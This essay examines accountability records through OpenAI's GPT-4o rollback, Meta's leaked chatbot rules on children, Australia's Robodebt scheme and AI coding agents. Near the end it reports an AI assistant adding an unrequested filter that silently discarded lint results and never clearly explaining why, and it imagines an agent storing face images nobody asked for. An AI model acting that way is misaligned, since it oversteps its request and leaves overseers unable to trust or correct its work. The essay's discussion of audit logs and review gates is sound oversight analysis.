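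The company therefore had figures that favoured the release but did not measure the harm, and its only evidence against the release was the testers' impressions. It knew that the two conflicted, but released the model because users had liked it. A week later, it described this as "the wrong call".

The testers' comments did not prevent any harm, but OpenAI later learned from them that its measurements had a blind spot. Monitoring contributed more to the quick withdrawal. The company watched early use and users' feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

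The account uses "we" throughout when assigning blame and doesn't name the person who approved the release or the testers who had doubts. This is defensible in a public statement, since an organisation can accept blame without exposing its staff to abuse, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the testers had the power to stop the release. The reforms suggest that they did not, because OpenAI promised that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

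### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had a much more detailed document. Its internal rules for chatbots ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. The news agency Reuters reported on the rules in August 2025, and Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

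The rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

The document prohibited chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable but let them praise a child's attractiveness, and it gave examples of both. Someone had thought about where to draw that line and had chosen a terrible place. The standards did note that the responses they permitted were not necessarily ideal.

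Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. Either three departments approved the document without catching the mistake, or some of the approvers read the examples and agreed with them. The list of approvals doesn't show which happened, so it offers very little reassurance. Reuters did not report what each department had checked or whether anyone had objected.

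This record gave the people who trained the chatbots instructions that permitted harm, but it also helped to repair the problem once an outsider had read it. Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them, and The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports a later change to the chatbots themselves. However, Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version.

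The document showed which departments were involved but not who wrote the passage or who could have removed it. The approvals might have reassured a cautious employee, but they became evidence of how many people had let the passage through. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Edward Markey cited them as part of the company's failure to deal with risks to minors.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found Meta's rules grim but called documents like this some of the best available sources on how AI systems can be expected to behave. He wants companies to be more open about such decisions. If Meta had published its rules, parents and child safety groups could have objected without waiting for a leak. Publication would also help people looking for gaps in the rules, but this seems a weak reason to hide how a chatbot is allowed to talk to children.

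### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, used automation but no machine learning. It demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits, based on a calculation that government lawyers had doubted from the start.

Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for a whole year. The scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the year, which is called income averaging. Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Their annual income is 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this becomes A$800 a fortnight, even for the 13 in which they earned nothing. The scheme could then demand repayment of benefits to which they were fully entitled.

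Officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with other evidence that the person's income was steady. Using it on a mass scale was attractive because it promised large savings for little work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. An official summary of its report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff worked out by hand.

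The scheme involved two departments. Human Services paid the benefits and wanted the new method, while Social Services was responsible for the law. They produced or commissioned plenty of documents, but the important ones had little effect:

| Record | What it contained | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, 2014 | A debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | Social Services held it, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not include it |
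| Proposal to a Cabinet committee, March 2015 | An assurance that officials would assess income as before | It did not mention averaging explicitly, and the scheme went ahead |
| Draft brief on a pilot, November 2015 | Results from a trial in which about 60% of people had not responded | It did not go to the head of Human Services |
| Consultants' report, 2017 | Criticism of how the scheme worked | Human Services never took delivery of it |
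| Tribunal decision, March 2017 | Averaging alone was not enough to prove a debt | The government did not appeal, the decision remained unpublished and the scheme continued |
| Outside legal advice, August 2018 | An opinion on whether averaging was lawful | Social Services paid for it but left it in draft |

InDaily Queensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports that a department lawyer, questioned by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, agreed that officials left unfavourable legal advice in draft and then never had to deal with it. A file can therefore contain the right warning in a form that lets everyone treat it as unfinished.

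Other warnings were never documented. The two departments held meetings about the proposal in October 2014 without an agenda or minutes. In 2017 the office that oversees the government's legal work asked Human Services whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, and decided not to pursue the matter after a conversation that nobody recorded. The office's representative agreed that an email confirming the discussion would have taken two minutes. The email would also have required the department's lawyer to confirm the answer in writing.

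People objected to robodebt. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, an assistant director worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised problems with her superiors in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. Welfare organisations complained to ministers. During that period, the minister responsible made the online system easier to use but left averaging in place.

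Even an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017 made little difference. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with an explanation that Human Services had changed the process to deal with the concerns. The Royal Commission found that explanation to be false. The Ombudsman's report relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report in the scheme's defence.

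The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General gave an opinion on the method, and closed the scheme in June 2020. By then it had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One of them, Felicity de Somerville, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight and could not afford medical care for her daughter. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

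### Who answered for Robodebt

The documents helped greatly to expose and repair this harm, though they did not prevent it. The Royal Commission used them to establish that officials had known about the legal problem since 2014. In June 2026 a court approved Australia's largest class action settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had budgeted for the scheme to save almost A$4.8 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22.

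The documents were less useful for showing who had decided what. An official who removed the reference to averaging from the Cabinet proposal testified that one of two managers had told him to, but he could not say which. A dated, one-sentence note of the instruction would have shown which manager gave it.

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, began only in April 2025, and published its report in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

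The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors. Their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the NACC did not think the remaining evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

One of the four people cleared was Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that he was told, in a brief he signed in February 2015, that averaging needed a change in the law. The later proposal to Cabinet indicated that it did not, and the Royal Commission criticised him for not asking why. In AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, Morrison responds that ministers must be able to rely on their departments and that the advice he followed was wrong. The NACC also attributed his failure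 to realise this to the departments. Several officials described intense pressure to deliver the savings that ministers wanted. Each side had a reason to hold the other responsible, and Morrison's signature on the brief did not settle who was.

Fear that a frank record might come out in court or in the press does not explain the silence very well. In *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution*, O'Donovan (2023) points out that the officials did not give ministers frank written warnings, even though they were writing Cabinet documents and legal advice, which Australian law strongly protects from disclosure. He calls this a control experiment. That is too strong for a single scheme with nothing to compare it with, but it is good evidence that secrecy alone does not make people candid. If the bank's staff are afraid of the head of digital banking, keeping their objections from the public will not help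 them much.

### Choices that no person made

In these cases, an investigator could at least look for a person who made the choice, but this is becoming harder in software. AI agents, which plan a task, edit files and run tests with little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. A large piece of code contains hundreds of small design choices, and an agent makes many of them without being asked.

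Stack Overflow's *Black box AI drift* describes one such choice, through the account of a developer who had asked an AI assistant for a simple lint rule, an automatic check that flags a certain pattern in code. The assistant also built an elaborate filter that quietly discarded some of the results. The developer noticed only because an unfamiliar term caught their eye as the code went past. They asked the assistant to explain its unrequested changes but never got a clear answer. This is one person's experience, but a similar change could easily have worse consequences.

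Suppose an engineer at the bank asks an agent to make failed log-ins easier to investigate. The agent writes 3,000 lines of code, including code that keeps the face image from every failed attempt for 90 days. This trades privacy for easier fault-finding. The tests pass, and the engineer approves the code without noticing the trade-off. Decision 14 does not mention these images, some of which show people who are not customers.

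Nobody at the bank had a reason for the original choice, so nobody can truthfully give one, but someone can give a reason for keeping it. If the engineer finds the stored images a month later, the head of digital banking might decide to keep them for two days because the fraud team needs them, or to delete them all, and would be responsible for that decision. The record should include the fact that the agent introduced the storage, when the engineer discovered it, and who then accepted or rejected it and why, without inventing an earlier discussion.

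The engineer is partly responsible for approving code without reading it. So is a manager who expects more code each day than anyone could read.

If the engineer asks the agent why it saved the images, it will probably give a sensible answer, perhaps that investigators need to see what the camera recorded. The agent bases this answer on the material available to it, such as the original request, the finished code and any notes it made while working. The answer may well be right, but a language model can explain another model's code just as fluently, so a convincing explanation is not evidence of what led to the choice. The bank should treat it as a guess until someone has checked it.

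The engineer can sometimes check the agent's explanation. If the agent says it saved the images because the request included the word "investigate", the engineer can run the task several times with that word and several times without it. If the agent saves the images just as often either way, its explanation is probably wrong. Notes made during the work are better evidence than an answer given a month later, though they may also leave out what mattered.

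People can also misreport their own reasons when they justify a decision afterward. But a manager who signs a reason becomes responsible for defending it. The risk committee can question the manager and remove them if the answer is bad, whereas questioning the agent only produces more text.

An audit trail helps with the more basic problem of finding out what happened. For a coding agent, this is an automatic log of the request, the model version, the files the agent changed, the commands it ran and the person who approved the result. With such a log, the bank could establish in minutes when it began to save the images and which customers were affected, but not whether saving them was justified.

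The log also creates a privacy risk. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an open-source agent that can read files, browse the web and send messages. They consider the traceability of such agents an unsolved problem, but also warn that stored transcripts can retain sensitive information long after a task is finished. If the bank's agent reads customer records while fixing a fault, those records may end up in its transcript, and the log then needs its own access limits and deletion date.

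Reviewing the choice before it takes effect would be better. The Stack Overflow writer had to question the assistant at every step, considers this unsustainable, and wants tools that flag their decisions and wait for a person to review them. The bank could require its agents to stop before they collect or keep personal data, change an error threshold, or give anyone new access. The list has to be short, because an engineer who gets 50 approval requests a day will soon approve them all without reading, leaving the bank with a longer record but no more scrutiny than before.

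### What the remedies cost and whether they work

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from cases where they were missing or failed. Studying these cases is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it can't show how often the remedies succeed, because there is seldom an inquiry when a remedy prevents a disaster.

Naming one owner with the power to refuse makes it clear whom to question. It slows work somewhat, since people have to wait for a busy person, and it may tempt colleagues to leave all the thinking to the owner. It is also not enough. Someone at OpenAI evidently could have stopped the GPT-4o update, and the company went ahead despite knowing about the testers' doubts. An owner whose success depends on launching will find it hard to refuse, so the bank would do better to choose someone who does not lose a bonus when a project is late.

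Adding a dissent field takes little work compared with answering what people write in it. Some staff will also record trivial objections to protect themselves, and others will leave the field blank because they do not want to annoy a manager. Robodebt is strong evidence that a written objection can be clear and correct but have no effect. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) therefore recommends that, within three months of receiving draft legal advice, officials either have it finalised or document their decision not to, with reasons. The same rule would suit the bank because it would prevent the privacy officer's objection from going unanswered until May 2027, though the head of digital banking could still answer it badly.

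Review dates work best when someone is already watching for trouble and can reverse the decision. OpenAI's experience is encouraging because the company noticed the problem and restored the old model within days. Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after the tribunal decision of March 2017. The difference was partly technical, because a company can replace a model much more easily than a government can repay hundreds of thousands of people, but OpenAI also looked at the complaints and acted on them. Reviews take staff away from new work and do little about permanent harm, since the bank can't recover leaked face data even if it stops collecting more.

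In these cases, outside readers were the best at catching harmful decisions. Reuters got Meta to remove its rules on children within weeks, though three departments had approved them. In Robodebt, the tribunal member who decided the March 2017 case found the central flaw by examining one person's debt. But outsiders need documents and the power to act on them. The Ombudsman depended on what the departments chose to supply, and the tribunal's decision settled one case without stopping the scheme.

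The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government make its business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, consider a body to audit automated decisions, and consult advocacy groups before changing the benefits system. It also wanted officials to document which vulnerable people a new scheme might affect and how they would deal with those people. These steps take time and may reveal sensitive information. A bank, for example, can't publish exactly how it detects impostors, but it could show the full file to an auditor and give customers a plain summary.

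The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. The NACC found that changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman were already in place, and it thought they should be enough to prevent similar corrupt conduct in future. That prediction will not be tested until someone next makes an expensive promise to a minister.

People who report concerns need protection, because outsiders often have no other way to learn about a project's problems, and they need someone to report to who does not run the project. Taylor sent her written criticisms as high as the head of the department, but the scheme continued. O'Donovan regards her detailed account as a model for the public service, but it did little to help her colleagues or the public at the time. Other staff told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

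People who speak up may still be at risk after an inquiry. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that a staff member at Services Australia, the agency that succeeded Human Services, alleges she was mistreated because she took part in the Royal Commission. The allegation is unproven, but colleagues who hear of it may keep their own doubts to themselves, whatever legal protections they have.

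Protecting people who speak up also burdens the organisation. It has to investigate reports that turn out to be mistaken, treat the accused fairly, and keep names confidential, which is very hard in a small team. If the bank's privacy officer is the only person who ever objected to face images, everyone will know who contacted the regulator. The bank could instead let the officer take an unanswered objection straight to the risk committee, and require that committee to approve any later attempt to dismiss or transfer the officer. The officer could then pursue the objection openly, through an ordinary procedure, without having to become a whistleblower.
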